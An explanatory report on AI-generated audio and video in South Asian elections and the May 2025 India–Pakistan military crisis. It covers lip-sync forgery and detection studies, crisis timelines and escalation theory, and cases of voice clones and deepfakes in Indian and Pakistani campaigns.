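# Synthetic Media in South Asian Elections and Military Crises, and the Risk of Escalation

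## What counts as synthetic media, and how does an India–Pakistan crisis unfold?

Synthetic media is video, images or audio that an AI model has generated or altered. Since 2023, political parties, state-linked accounts, influencers and anonymous users across South Asia have used it in election campaigns. It also circulated in May 2025, while India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, fired missiles at each other. A faked campaign speech may lose a candidate votes, but a faked announcement by a general during a missile exchange could reach people who are deciding whether to fire again.

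### The kinds of false material

A lot of false material is made without AI. Recycled footage is genuine film from another time or place, or a video game clip, presented as current events. After the fighting of May 2025, for example, a 2015 video circulated as proof that India had bombed an alleged Pakistani nuclear store, according to the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), a reconstruction of the conflict by the political scientist Christopher Clary. A cheapfake is a clip made misleading by ordinary editing, such as cutting a sentence short or slowing a speech until the speaker sounds drunk.

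Synthetic media, strictly defined, includes model-generated pictures and video, voice clones (speech generated to sound like a particular person), and lip-synced video, in which a model redraws a real speaker's mouth to match words the speaker never said. A clip that combines a cloned voice with genuine footage also counts as synthetic, because a model made part of it.

"Deepfake" is a narrower term than "synthetic media". It covers synthetic media that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do, so an AI-generated picture of a burning airfield is synthetic but not a deepfake. The term dates from November 2017, when a Reddit user posted fabricated intimate videos with swapped faces, and scholars still mostly associate it with face swaps. *What Exactly is a Deepfake?* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2025) sorted the definitions in 659 academic papers. About 95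 per cent described transferring one person's identity onto another, and only 9 per cent described altering a person who remains recognisably themselves (a paper could fall under both). These figures count definitions, not clips, but they suggest that the usual academic definition fits lip-synced press conferences poorly. *Ariadne's Thread of LipSync* (She, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a face swap as an attack on identity and a lip-synced clip as an attack on fact. In a lip-synced press conference, the speaker and setting are real but the words are false.

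### From a press conference to a lip-synced fake

A forger who wants to alter a genuine televised briefing by a military spokesman needs new speech in the spokesman's voice, and software can produce it in two ways. Text-to-speech turns a written script into audio. Voice conversion takes a recording of somebody else reading the script and changes the voice while keeping the words. Both can work from a limited sample of the target's speech (Zong, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *Lip-Focused Audio-Visual Consistency Detects Speech-Content Manipulation beyond Coarse Synchronization*), and a public spokesman has hours of it online.

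The next step is to match the mouth to the new audio. Wav2Lip, a widely used model from 2020, masks the lower part of the face in each frame and generates a new mouth to fit the sound. During training, a second network penalised mismatches between the lips and the audio. The upper face, head position and room stay as they were in the original footage. Newer systems use diffusion, the technique behind most current image generators, and can also generate head movements.

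The forger then puts the altered passage back into the real recording, with genuine footage on either side. The passage needs to last only a few seconds.

A lip-synced video shows few errors, partly because so little of it is altered. She and colleagues point out that the altered patch is small and the authentic face around it swamps the traces of forgery, which defeats detectors built for face swaps. The model is also optimised to match the lips to the sound, which is what a suspicious viewer checks, and diffusion models have largely removed the jitter around the mouth that gave older fakes away. *LoCC* (2026), a detection method for lip-synced video, relies on slight inconsistencies in the mouth region from one frame to the next. She and colleagues use head movement instead. People move their heads with the rhythm and stress of their speech, so head movements carried over from the original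 film still match the original words.

Few viewers would catch that. Zong and colleagues asked ten people to judge short clips, and the results split sharply by type:

| Clip | Share judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Genuine video | 92% |
| Real speech spliced over the video, mouth unaltered | 87–88% |
| Lip-synced with Wav2Lip | 35–37% |

Guessing would score about 50 per cent, so the viewers did worse than chance on the lip-synced clips and took nearly two-thirds of them for real. The panel was only ten people in their twenties, and none of the clips ran longer than seven seconds. However, Wav2Lip is now an old model, and a few seconds is about as much as a forger needs. People did better in a larger test, *FakeParts* (2025), where 80 participants averaged 75 per cent on a mix of genuine and partly altered videos. That mix included crude changes of visual style, though, and subtle local edits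 were harder to spot. According to *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), earlier experiments found that listeners cannot reliably identify synthetic speech even when they are listening for it, and that viewers overrate their ability to spot fake video.

Software does better. The detector that Zong and colleagues built caught 93 to 95 per cent of the Wav2Lip fakes but only 83 per cent of fakes from a generator absent from its training data. They did not test it on compressed clips, and messaging apps compress the clips people share. The simplest way to check a doctored press conference is still to find the original recording and compare the two.

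### Two nuclear-armed neighbours

Crises between India and Pakistan tend to follow a pattern. Gunmen or bombers attack in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blames militant groups based in Pakistan and accuses the Pakistani state of sponsoring them, Pakistan denies it, and India retaliates. Each round has gone further than the one before. After an attack at Uri killed 19 soldiers in 2016, India sent troops on raids across the Line of Control, the military line that divides Kashmir. After a bombing at Pulwama killed 40 paramilitary police in 2019, the two air forces struck at each other's territory for the first time since the 1971 war.

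India has declared that it will not use nuclear weapons first. Pakistan has refused to make the same promise because it wants the possibility of nuclear use to deter a large conventional attack as well. For *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, McClafferty (2026) interviewed 30 experts, former diplomats and former officers from both countries on behalf of BASIC, a London think tank, with British government funding. Indian strategists told her that India has room to punish Pakistan with conventional weapons without provoking a nuclear reply, and that May 2025 proved it. Pakistani strategists denied that any such room exists and said their counterstrikes in May 2025 had closed it. One interviewee called this mismatch "one of the most alarming elements" of the crisis, since each side may take bigger risks next time, encouraged by a success that the other does not recognise.

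India and Pakistan share a long land border, and the short distances make matters worse because a ballistic missile could reach its target within minutes. An unpowered projectile that travels a distance R on the path requiring the least launch energy stays in the air for about √(2R/g) seconds, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. That is a little over six minutes for the roughly 700 kilometres between Islamabad and New Delhi, and under three minutes for a target 130 kilometres from the launcher. The formula ignores engine burn and air resistance, so it gives only the order of magnitude, but accounting for them would not plausibly raise the flight time to hours.

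A military hotline and outside pressure have helped to slow these crises down. The hotline connects the two armies' Directors General of Military Operations (DGMOs). Officers have sometimes avoided using it during crises for fear that the other side would use it to deceive them, and they can settle the terms of a ceasefire only after political leaders have decided to seek one. Outside pressure has come mainly from the United States, which has acted as go-between in earlier confrontations. Saudi Arabia, Iran, the United Arab Emirates and Britain also urged restraint in 2025.

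### The May 2025 crisis, day by day

The May 2025 crisis brought the worst fighting between India and Pakistan in decades. All times below are in Indian Standard Time, which is half an hour ahead of Pakistan's.

| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 April | Gunmen kill 26 people at Pahalgam, a tourist spot in Indian-administered Kashmir. The Resistance Front, an offshoot of the Pakistan-based group Lashkar-e-Taiba, claims the attack and later withdraws the claim. |
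| 23–24 April | India suspends the Indus Waters Treaty, which divides the rivers the two countries share, and expels Pakistani diplomats. Pakistan expels Indian diplomats, halts trade and closes its airspace to Indian aircraft. |
| 25 April–6 May | The armies exchange fire across the Line of Control. |
| 7 May, 1:05–1:30 am | India strikes nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistan-administered Kashmir and names the campaign Operation Sindoor. Pakistan engages Indian aircraft. |
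| 7–9 May | Drones and air-defence fire fill two nights. India attacks Pakistani air-defence radars. |
| 9 May, 9:30 pm | US Vice President JD Vance telephones Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi to warn of a dramatic escalation. |
| 10 May, after midnight | India strikes at least 11 military sites, including Nur Khan airbase near Islamabad. Pakistan fires missiles and drones at Indian bases under the name Operation Bunyanum Marsoos. |
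| 10 May, 8 am | Reuters reports, citing Pakistan's military, that the prime minister has called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which controls the nuclear arsenal. By 11 am the defence minister denies it. |
| 10 May, 9:15 am | Pakistan's DGMO rings his Indian counterpart, who does not answer. India says he was in a meeting. |
| 10 May, 1:15 and 3:30 pm | The two DGMOs speak twice and agree to cease fire from 5 pm. |
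| 10 May, 5:25 pm | US President Donald Trump announces the ceasefire. India confirms it at about 6 pm without mentioning the United States. |

Much of this remains in dispute, including who was behind the Pahalgam attack. India holds Pakistan responsible, while Pakistan denies any part in it and calls it a false-flag operation that India staged or exploited as a pretext. Most foreign governments were willing to accept India's conclusion because of Pakistan's long record of backing militants, though India released little evidence tying the Pakistani state to this group. As a result of this disagreement, India dates the start of the crisis to 22 April and Pakistan dates it to 7 May.

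The losses of 7 May are also disputed. Pakistan says it shot down six Indian jets. India at first neither confirmed nor denied any loss. On 31 May its Chief of Defence Staff, General Anil Chauhan, publicly acknowledged that India had lost jets, but he gave no number and rejected Pakistan's figure. The Stimson Center account, published three days earlier, finds evidence for up to four. Pakistan says the strikes killed 40 civilians, while India says they killed more than 100 terrorists and has acknowledged no civilian deaths. Clary doubts the Indian figure because Pakistan had ample warning and had been emptying likely targets.

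India says Pakistan attacked 15 places with drones on the night of 7 May and sent more the following night. Pakistan's military denied making any such attack before the last night of the fighting. Footage and debris show that Indian air defences were firing at something. Because of the denial, when India struck targets in Lahore and Karachi on 8 May, the Pakistani public saw a new act of aggression rather than the measured reply India considered it to be.

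Accounts of the final night differ even on timing. McClafferty puts the strike on Nur Khan at 2:30 am Indian time, while the Stimson Center account puts it at 3:00 am. Pakistan's military spokesman said that India had fired six missiles that landed on India's side of the border, but Clary found no evidence of this. Pakistan claimed major damage at 15 Indian airbases. India admitted limited damage at four sites, and neither photographs nor satellite images support Pakistan's claim.

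It is also unclear who ended the fighting and what had alarmed Washington. Pakistan thanked the United States for its mediation, while India insists that the two armies settled it between themselves at Pakistan's request. On 8 May Vance called the conflict "fundamentally none of our business", but he phoned Modi the next day. In CNN's chronology, the intelligence that changed his mind arrived before the strikes of 10 May, so those strikes cannot have caused the alarm. The Wall Street Journal later reported that the intelligence concerned an Indian cruise missile launch. Clary thinks it could also have concerned Pakistani preparations to fire ballistic missiles or a change in the readiness of Pakistan's nuclear forces.

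### Three ways a conflict escalates

A conflict escalates when its scope or intensity crosses a threshold that at least one side regards as significant. McClafferty takes this definition from a 2008 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Because escalation defined this way depends partly on perception, a government can cross a threshold without knowing it exists. The RAND study therefore distinguishes three kinds of escalation.

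Escalation is deliberate when a government knowingly crosses a threshold to gain an advantage. McClafferty classifies both India's strikes of 7 May and Pakistan's missile attack of 10 May as deliberate, and thinks deliberate choices drove most of the crisis. Threats can deter this kind of escalation because the government is weighing possible gains against possible losses.

Inadvertent escalation happens when one side acts deliberately but misjudges how the other will interpret the act. In the autumn of 1950, United Nations forces pushed north through Korea, believing that China would stay out. China saw the advance as an intolerable threat and sent in its army. Threats do not prevent this kind of escalation, because the side that escalates does not realise it is doing so. It needs to understand better what its adversary fears. McClafferty sees the gravest risk of this kind in the strike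 on Nur Khan, which is close to the headquarters of Pakistan's nuclear command. Former Indian officers told her that India had not aimed at nuclear facilities, but Pakistani commanders could have read the strike as preparation to destroy their ability to retaliate.

Accidental escalation starts with an event no commander intended, such as a navigation error or a technical fault. On 24 August 1940, German bombers hit London by mistake. British aircraft raided Berlin the next night, and the exchange helped to bring on the Blitz. Reliable equipment and strict procedures make such accidents less likely but don't rule them out. In 2022, during peacetime, India accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile that landed in Pakistan, and Pakistan did not retaliate. McClafferty judges that a similar launch during the May 2025 crisis could have been mistaken for a deliberate attack and drawn immediate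 retaliation.

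## How have Indian election campaigns used AI-generated audio and video?

Before Delhi's state election in 2020, Prime Minister Narendra Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) circulated videos of one of its politicians, Manoj Tiwari, attacking a rival party in English and in Haryanvi, a language spoken around Delhi. Tiwari is not fluent in either language. The party had used AI to imitate his voice, and many people who forwarded the videos did not realise it, according to Outlook's *The Rise of AI Deception in Elections*. The videos went out to about 5,800 WhatsApp groups.

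By the 2024 general election, almost any candidate could afford the same technique. More than 640 million people voted, in seven phases from 19 April to 1 June. Parties openly used AI to recreate dead leaders, translate speeches and telephone voters. Other people, mostly unidentified, used it to make actors, newsreaders and politicians appear to say things they had not said.

### Dead leaders, dubbed speeches and cloned callers

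AI recreations of dead leaders were most conspicuous in Tamil Nadu, a southern state where two regional parties, the DMK and the AIADMK, have long alternated in power. In January 2024 a DMK youth conference showed a video of M. Karunanidhi, who had been the state's chief minister for two decades and died in 2018, in his usual dark glasses and yellow scarf. The party authorised the video, according to PBS's *India's latest election embraced AI technology*, an essay by the researchers Vandinika Shukla and Bruce Schneier. In other clips he praised his son, M. K. Stalin, the current chief minister. The AIADMK responded in February with a recreation of the voice of its former leader J. Jayalalithaa, who died in 2016. The voice asked voters to support the party's present head, Edappadi Palaniswami, and The Star's *Ghost in the machine* (2024) quotes it calling the state government "corrupt and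 useless".

Small local firms made the videos. Muonium, in Chennai, made one of Karunanidhi for the DMK politician T. R. Baalu. The Nation's *Deepfake videos and images grow ahead of Indian polls, stirring unease* reports that Muonium's founder, Senthil Nayagam, said a visual-effects artist would once have needed three days for such a job. A DMK spokesman told the newspaper that the party wanted AI clips as entertainment to draw crowds.

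Few Tamil voters can have believed that Karunanidhi was alive, so the clips hardly deceived anyone about who was speaking. But they did attribute new political opinions to people who could no longer object. In Kanyakumari, a constituency in the far south of Tamil Nadu, the campaign of Vijay Vasanth, a member of parliament from Congress, the main national opposition party, made a two-minute clip of his dead father asking for votes. In it the father says, "even though my body left you all, my soul is still around", so viewers could tell that the clip was artificial.

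In West Bengal, the Communist Party of India (Marxist) released an AI-generated video of Buddhadeb Bhattacharjee urging people to "save the country and the state". Bhattacharjee, a former chief minister, was 80 and too ill to appear in public. Because he was still alive, a viewer who did not know the video was AI-generated could easily have taken it for a new recording.

Translation was the most ordinary use. Modi speaks mainly in Hindi, which many southern and eastern voters do not understand well. Since 2022 his party has used an AI tool called Bhashini, built into his mobile app, to produce voiceovers of his speeches in eight languages, including Tamil, Telugu and Bengali. At one event Modi told the audience to put on earphones and hear him in Tamil as he spoke. To advertise their skills, AI companies cloned his voice and dubbed his monthly radio programme. Congress planned to translate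 the speeches of Rahul Gandhi, its best-known leader, according to Rediff's *GenAI Debuts In Lok Sabha Polls* (2024). Unlike a rally audience wearing earphones, people who receive a dubbed clip on WhatsApp may not know that they are hearing a translation, as the Tiwari videos had already shown.

Campaigns also used phone calls in which software cloned a politician's voice and inserted each voter's name, so that the politician seemed to be calling in person. The best-known supplier was Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who does business as The Indian Deepfaker and runs Polymath Synthetic Media Solutions, a Rajasthan firm with nine employees that offered voice cloning in 117 languages. He told Rediff that he used to get one or two political requests a year, but received more than a hundred in October and November 2023. Sumit Savara, a consultant who supplied calls to a party in Rajasthan, told Outlook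 that they cost about two rupees (roughly two US cents) each in batches of 10,000.

Accounts differ on whether voters could talk back. Shukla and Schneier describe voters discussing local issues with an AI impersonation of their representative. Outlook reported that the calls did not allow conversation, and that Jadoun had tried a two-way system only in one small block of Rajasthan. That system transcribed the voter's reply, passed the text to a language model and spoke the model's answer in the politician's cloned voice, with a delay of around 300 milliseconds. Real conversations were therefore probably rare in 2024, and most calls were recordings with a name added.

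### Who paid, and who labelled it

The most often repeated figure, that parties spent 50 million dollars on authorised AI content, deserves little weight. Shukla and Schneier give it as an estimate, and DGAP, a German foreign-policy institute, repeats their figure. Gupta and Mathews (2024), in *India's Experiments with AI in the 2024 Elections*, describe it as a projection made before the polls. Even if the estimate is right, AI content made up about 0.3 per cent of total election spending, which DGAP puts at 16 billion dollars. The calls can't have accounted for much of the 50 million. Jadoun's firm hoped to make one to ten million of them before voting began, at two rupees a minute, according to The Secretariat's *In Elections 2024, Don't Believe Everything You See*. Ten million one-minute calls would have earned the firm about a quarter of a million dollars.

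People outside the industry cannot easily check who commissioned a given piece of AI-generated campaign material. Jadoun told Index on Censorship's *How artificial intelligence is influencing elections in India* (2024) that parties approached him through their public-relations agencies and consultants, and that non-disclosure agreements stopped him from naming clients. A party can therefore use a firm's work and truthfully say that it has no contract with the firm.

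Whether AI-generated campaign material was labelled depended on who made it. Jadoun said his calls opened with a notice that the voice was AI-generated, and he put a visible watermark on his videos. Outlook doubted that such a notice would mean much to rural voters who had never heard of voice cloning. Archis Chowdhury, a journalist at the fact-checking site BOOM, said in New Lines Magazine's *AI and Deepfakes Played a Big Role in India's Elections* that satirical material mostly carried no label.

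AI-generated satire was plentiful. In February 2024 Congress posted a parody on Instagram in which Modi's face and cloned voice performed a pop song called "Chor" (thief), with new words about his closeness to the industrialist Gautam Adani. The BJP answered with its own videos, including one set to a patriotic song in the cloned voice of Mahendra Kapoor, a singer who died in 2008. *Deepfakes Underwhelm As Political Parties Rely On Cheap AI Voice Clones* (Rebelo, 2024) reports that the BJP also relied on a network of Facebook and Instagram pages, not openly affiliated with it, to post AI satire of its rivals. Modi had warned journalists about deepfakes in 2023, but during the campaign he reposted a synthetic video of himself dancing and praised its creativity.

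### Fakes that voters could take for real

Deceptive clips had already circulated during state elections in late 2023. In Telangana, hundreds of thousands of voters received a video in which a serving minister appeared to ask them to vote against his own government, according to Outlook Business' *Deepfake Elections*. In Madhya Pradesh, forgers doctored clips of a popular television quiz so that the host seemed to ask contestants about state politics.

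The most famous fakes of the 2024 general election were a 30-second video of the film star Aamir Khan and a 41-second video of another star, Ranveer Singh. Both men appeared to say that Modi had broken his promises and failed on the economy, and both videos ended with the Congress symbol and the slogan "Vote for Justice, Vote for Congress". The Singh video was made from footage in which he had praised Modi. Reuters confirmed that both videos were fake. Its article *Deepfakes of Bollywood stars spark worries of AI meddling in India election* (Kalra, Vengattil and Pandya) reported that they were viewed more than half a million times in about a week.

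Most of those views came from one post by Sujata Paul, a Congress spokesperson, who shared the Singh video with her 16,000 followers on 17 April. The post reached 438,000 views. X had labelled the video as manipulated media. Paul told Reuters that she knew about the label but did not want to delete the post, because she had thought the man was a lookalike and found the video creative. The post disappeared hours after Reuters sent questions to the party's social media head. Khan complained to the Mumbai police, who opened a case against unnamed people. Reuters could not establish who made either video, so the evidence shows that a party official spread one of them, but not that the party commissioned it.

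Both sides used clones of Rahul Gandhi's voice. In one video, a cloned voice was added to footage of him filing his nomination papers, so that he seemed to resign and announce that he was leaving for his grandfather's house in Italy. His mother was born there, and opponents have long used that against him. BOOM traced the pictures to genuine footage of 3 April posted by *The Hindu* newspaper. Later that month, Congress supporters shared a clip of another clone of his voice taking the oath as prime minister, according to *Viral Audio Clip Of Rahul Gandhi Swearing In As PM Is AI-Generated* (Chowdhury, 2024).

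Three more voice clones appeared just before Delhi voted on 25 May. In two videos, cloned newsreaders announced invented opinion polls that put Mahabal Mishra, a candidate of the Aam Aadmi Party (AAP), well ahead in West Delhi. Rebelo found that a Facebook page had paid between 4,500 and 5,000 rupees, about 60 dollars, to promote each video. The third was "leaked" audio of a telephone call that never took place, between the YouTuber Dhruv Rathee and Swati Maliwal, an AAP politician. Maliwal had accused an aide to the party's leader of assaulting her. One post carrying the audio had more than 91,600 views, and Rebelo saw no Community Notes, X's user-written corrections, on the posts that shared it.

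These fakes were cheap, and anyone could make them. Jadoun told Rebelo that a website would clone ten voices for less than five dollars, and that a face swap needed one photograph and took under three minutes. Mayank Vatsa, a professor whose department built a detection tool, thought that convincing lip-sync in Hindi and other Indian languages was still scarce because developers had trained most models on English. That would explain why audio caused so much of the harm in 2024. Vatsa expected convincing lip-sync to become more common as Indian-language models improved.

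### The Amit Shah clip

The false video that led to the most arrests in the campaign involved no AI. In late April a clip circulated in which Amit Shah, the home minister and Modi's closest ally, seemed to promise an end to reservations, the quotas in government jobs and universities for lower castes and tribal communities. Those groups make up a large part of the electorate. Somebody had cut a speech Shah gave at a rally in Telangana to reverse its meaning. According to ANI's *Amit Shah's Fake Video Case*, he had said that a BJP government there would withdraw "unconstitutional reservations to Muslims" and protect the other groups' quotas. NewsMeter's *Amit Shah fake video case* reports that the outlet debunked the clip on 27 April and that many news outlets had filmed the original speech.

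The clip was therefore a cheapfake and easy to disprove. Police pursued it much harder than the Bollywood videos. Assam's police arrested Reetom Singh, a Congress campaign worker, as Scroll reported. Delhi's police detained Arun Reddy on 3 May. The Straits Times' *India opposition social media chief arrested over doctored video* describes him as Congress's social media chief, while ANI says only that he ran an account called Spirit of Congress. Police had already arrested five other Congress workers. Congress president Mallikarjun Kharge denied that the party was circulating the video and said that the BJP was the expert in such things.

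Delhi's police answer to the home ministry, which Shah ran, and a cybercrime unit in the same ministry filed the complaint. That may explain the difference in effort better than any difference in harm. The police also had no suspect in Khan's case, whereas named accounts had posted the Shah clip.

Shah accused Congress of making a deepfake, and the Election Commission responded by warning parties against misusing AI tools. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, classify the clip as ordinary editing, a technique as old as videotape, and judge that it influenced the campaign more than the synthetic clips did. The video was false, as Shah said, but it was not a deepfake. Each time a politician calls an edited clip a deepfake, it becomes easier for the next politician to dismiss a genuine clip as one.

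Scholars call that advantage the liar's dividend. Darapaneni and colleagues estimate its size with Bayes' rule. Suppose that a share π of the political recordings in circulation is synthetic, that a detector catches a fraction s of synthetic recordings, and that it wrongly flags a fraction f of genuine ones. If no recordings carry a verified signature, the probability that a recording which passes the detector is genuine is

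P = (1 − π)(1 − f) / [(1 − π)(1 − f) + π(1 − s)].

If a detector catches 70 per cent of synthetic recordings and wrongly flags 5 per cent of genuine ones, a recording that passes has a 97 per cent chance of being genuine when one recording in ten is synthetic, and an 88 per cent chance when three in ten are. A careful voter should therefore go on believing most recordings that pass. A politician who dismisses a recording as a deepfake gains mainly from supporters who want a reason to disbelieve it, and this calculation does not describe how they judge recordings.

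Jadoun told Index on Censorship that some campaigns had asked him for poor-quality fakes of their own candidate to help them discredit any damaging genuine footage that came out later. Another client wanted him to make a genuine but embarrassing video look like a deepfake.

### State elections from 2024 to 2026

On 19 November 2024, the evening before Maharashtra voted, the BJP publicised audio clips in which Supriya Sule, an opposition member of parliament, and Nana Patole, the state's Congress president, seemed to discuss turning bitcoin into campaign money. Both said the voices were not theirs, and Sule complained to the Election Commission and the police. Her cousin Ajit Pawar, who had joined the BJP's alliance, said he recognised the voices. Fact-checkers ran the clips through detection software and judged most of them to be AI-generated.

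That is weaker proof than the debunking of the Shah clip. A fact-checker can compare an edited speech with the original, but an alleged private call has no original to compare. Detection software gives only a probability, which is less reliable for compressed audio. The timing also made the accusation harder to answer. Indian law bans campaigning in the last 48 hours before a vote, so the accused politicians had one night to respond, too little time for anyone to establish whether the clips were real. The BJP's alliance won by a landslide, so the clips probably did not decide the result.

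In Bihar, which voted in November 2025, the dispute over an AI video was more about taste than deception. On 10 September the state's Congress unit posted a video in which Modi's mother, who died in 2022, comes to him in a dream and scolds him for using her to win votes. Viewers were unlikely to mistake the dream for a real recording. The BJP called it an insult to a dead woman and to mothers generally, Delhi's police opened a case, and the Patna High Court ordered the video's removal a week after it appeared. The BJP had used a dead singer's cloned voice in 2024 and Tamil parties had recreated their own dead leaders, but the Bihar video came from a rival party.

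The BJP's Assam unit posted its own AI video that same September, ahead of the state election due in 2026. It depicts an Assam without the BJP, where Muslims in skullcaps and burqas fill the airport, the tea estates and other public places, and a caption puts the Muslim share of the population at 90 per cent. The share was about 34 per cent at the last census, in 2011. Congress complained to the police, and petitioners asked the Supreme Court to order the video's removal. Like the Bihar clip, the video was obviously synthetic, but it made a false prediction about a religious minority in a state with a history of communal killing, and an AI label would not have corrected that prediction.

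Assam, Kerala, Tamil Nadu and West Bengal all voted in the spring of 2026, just after national rules made labels on synthetic content compulsory. In Tamil Nadu, AI recreations of dead leaders had been a novelty in early 2024 but had since become a routine part of party events. South First's *Election, AI strategists and borrowed charisma* reports that an AI-generated Karunanidhi assured voters at the DMK's 75th anniversary that Stalin was his true successor, and that an AI-generated likeness of Jayalalithaa criticised the government at an event led by Palaniswami.

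### Why creators make it, and whether they mean to deceive

For *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed 37 people in Bangalore, Delhi and Mumbai between 3 and 21 June 2024. The interviewees included people who make AI-generated material, such as political consultants, influencers, advertisers and founders of AI firms, as well as fact-checkers and journalists. They concluded that Indian creators mostly wanted to persuade, and often made the use of AI obvious on purpose.

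Synthetic portrayals of politicians differ in whether the audience can tell that AI was involved and whether they flatter or attack the politician.

| Name in the study | Use of AI | Portrayal | Indian example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft fake | Obvious | Flattering | Modi dancing on a rapper's stage |
| Auth fake | Hidden | Flattering, authorised by the person shown | A candidate's speech dubbed into another language |
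| Deep roast | Obvious | Hostile | Opposition leaders' faces swapped into a Bollywood scene about failure |
| Deepfake | Hidden | Hostile | Rahul Gandhi "resigning" |

The study's "deepfake" is much narrower than the usual one. It leaves out the dancing Modi, although he never danced.

Creators gave practical reasons for being open about their use of AI. Ritwick Shrivastav, a consultant, said his team had made an image of a candidate "more cartoony" so that viewers would know it was not real, and that people who liked the message did not care. Others feared legal trouble. After a deepfake of the actress Rashmika Mandanna caused a scandal in 2023 and Modi spoke against the technology, Jadoun stopped creating for a time and thought his business was over. He then signed an ethical pledge with other makers and began watermarking. Influencers worried about their reputations. Balram Vishwakarma,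 who runs a marketing firm and a successful Instagram page, said the industry was small and he would get no more work if colleagues caught him doing something shady.

Even a small loss of anonymity seems to deter people from cloning voices. Indian fact-checkers told Daepp and colleagues that they saw fewer clones made with ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning service, after it introduced a fee of one dollar a month. The fee was negligible, but paying it tied each user to an identifiable account.

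These interviewees may not have been candid, since a consultant who fears prosecution has reason both to avoid deceiving voters and to hide it from researchers if he does. Daepp and colleagues accept that fear of the law and of disgrace does little to restrain people who post anonymously. The people who forged the Khan and Singh clips and the Maliwal call remain unidentified, so researchers could not have interviewed them about their intentions.

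Jadoun's account suggests that campaigns wanted more deceptive material than he would make. He told New Lines Magazine that he refused between 50 and 70 requests. Clients asked for recordings of rivals blundering through speeches and for opponents' faces on explicit images, and he told Index on Censorship that a lot of what parties or their agents wanted was "on these lines". He gave up political work after the second phase of voting. He benefits from looking scrupulous, but he had no obvious reason to invent requests that embarrassed his customers. He thought parties had stopped bringing such jobs to companies because they could do them themselves.

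The claim that persuasion and ridicule outweighed deception holds up well for 2024 when judged by number of cases. *2024 Elections Report* (Jacob, 2024) found AI-generated material in only 12 of the 258 election fact-checks that BOOM published between March and May. Gupta and Mathews likewise concluded that AI mostly strengthened persuasion and satire that campaigns already practised.

The claim describes what reached voters less well, partly because the categories leave gaps. The Khan and Singh videos hid their use of AI and used the two men's popularity, without permission, to attack someone else. Gandhi's fake oath flattered him without his authorisation. Neither case fits any row of the table, and both misled people about what a real person had said. Openly synthetic material can also mislead, as the Assam video did about who lives in the state.

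Creators also hid their use of AI in written posts. One influencer told Daepp and colleagues that operators used ChatGPT to vary the wording of paid posts, because fact-checkers spot a campaign when hundreds of accounts publish the same caption. Even if each post expressed an honest opinion, the campaign misled readers about how many people held it.

Deceptive fakes also cluster at times when corrections come too late. Daepp and colleagues found that political deepfakes were largely confined to short periods when perceptions were changing fast, and gave pre-election blackouts and border skirmishes as examples. The Delhi voice clones and the Maharashtra audio fit that pattern.

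The evidence on whether voters believed any of this material is poor. The interview study drew mainly on experts and professionals, not audiences. Shares and views do not measure belief. The X user who posted Gandhi's "resignation", for example, wrote in the caption that he did not know whether the video was true or edited. Paul's explanation that she mistook a digital forgery of Singh for a lookalike is the closest thing to testimony from someone deceived by a fake. But she was a party spokesperson with a warning label in front of her, and she had good reason to claim an innocent mistake.

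## How has synthetic media been used in elections in Pakistan, Bangladesh, Sri Lanka and Nepal?

Imran Khan, Pakistan's prime minister until 2022, campaigned in the general election of 8 February 2024 from prison. He had been in jail since August 2023 on charges he says his opponents invented. His party, Pakistan Tehreek-e-Insaf (PTI), could not hold public rallies, and a ban kept it off television, according to The Daily Star's *PTI navigates blackouts to keep campaign alive*. PTI live-streamed to its supporters instead, but Bytes 4 All, a Pakistani group that monitors internet freedom, recorded four social media shutdowns during the streams in January 2024, each lasting hours.

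### A prisoner's cloned voice

PTI had by then begun campaigning with a clone of Khan's voice. For an online rally on 17 December 2023, Khan sent shorthand notes through his lawyers. Party staff expanded them into a speech in his style, and software from ElevenLabs turned the text into audio. Dawn's *Ex-PM Imran uses AI voice clone to campaign from jail* (2023) describes a four-minute speech played over old footage at the end of a five-hour stream. A caption periodically identified the audio as the "AI voice of Imran Khan based on his notes".

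PTI still wanted the clone to be convincing. Jibran Ilyas, who ran the party's social media from Chicago, told The Nation (*In the "Year of Elections," Is AI on the Ballot?*) that he wanted the audience to feel Khan was there, "but with the disclaimer". His colleague Azhar Mashwani estimated that the clone was 60 to 65 per cent similar to Khan's real voice, and told Dawn that this was close enough for listeners to think Khan himself was speaking. Genuine recordings of Khan at the start and end made it more convincing. One listener in Lahore was unconvinced and found the grammar strange.

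After the vote the party released a second speech, in which the cloned voice claimed victory. *Imran Khan's 'Victory Speech' From Jail Shows A.I.'s Peril and Promise* (The New York Times, 2024) reported that this one also carried a disclaimer. The voice announced that "we have won the 2024 election with a two-thirds majority", in the translation given in *Things are absolutely bonkers in Pakistan right now* (Sloan, 2024). Candidates backed by PTI had won 93 of the 264 seats in the official count, more than any party but only about a third, and PTI says that officials falsified results. Listeners could learn from the disclaimer how PTI had made the speech, but not whether its disputed claim of victory was true.

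PTI had been less open about its first prominent use of AI. During protests over Khan's initial arrest in May 2023, his X account posted a picture of a lone woman facing riot police. The picture turned out to have been made with Midjourney, an image generator, according to VOA's *Pakistan's Electoral Laboratory Shows the Drawbacks and Incentives of AI Technology*.

Asad Toor, a freelance journalist who covered the election, told VOA that he thought Khan's AI appeals had raised turnout and "turned the tide" (*Deepfakes, Internet Access Cuts Make Election Coverage Hard, Journalists Say*, 2024). He had no way to separate their effect from other possible reasons Khan's supporters turned out, including anger at Khan's treatment. Commonwealth election observers later concluded that official decisions had consistently limited PTI (Dawn, 2025).

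### Faked boycotts

On 7 February, the day before the vote, an X user posted a recording in which Khan seemed to announce an election boycott. The voice first complained about arrests, the loss of PTI's election symbol and a compromised election commission. PTI had made all of those complaints itself, so only the boycott was out of character. The post drew 172,200 views, according to the Pakistani fact-checker Soch Fact Check.

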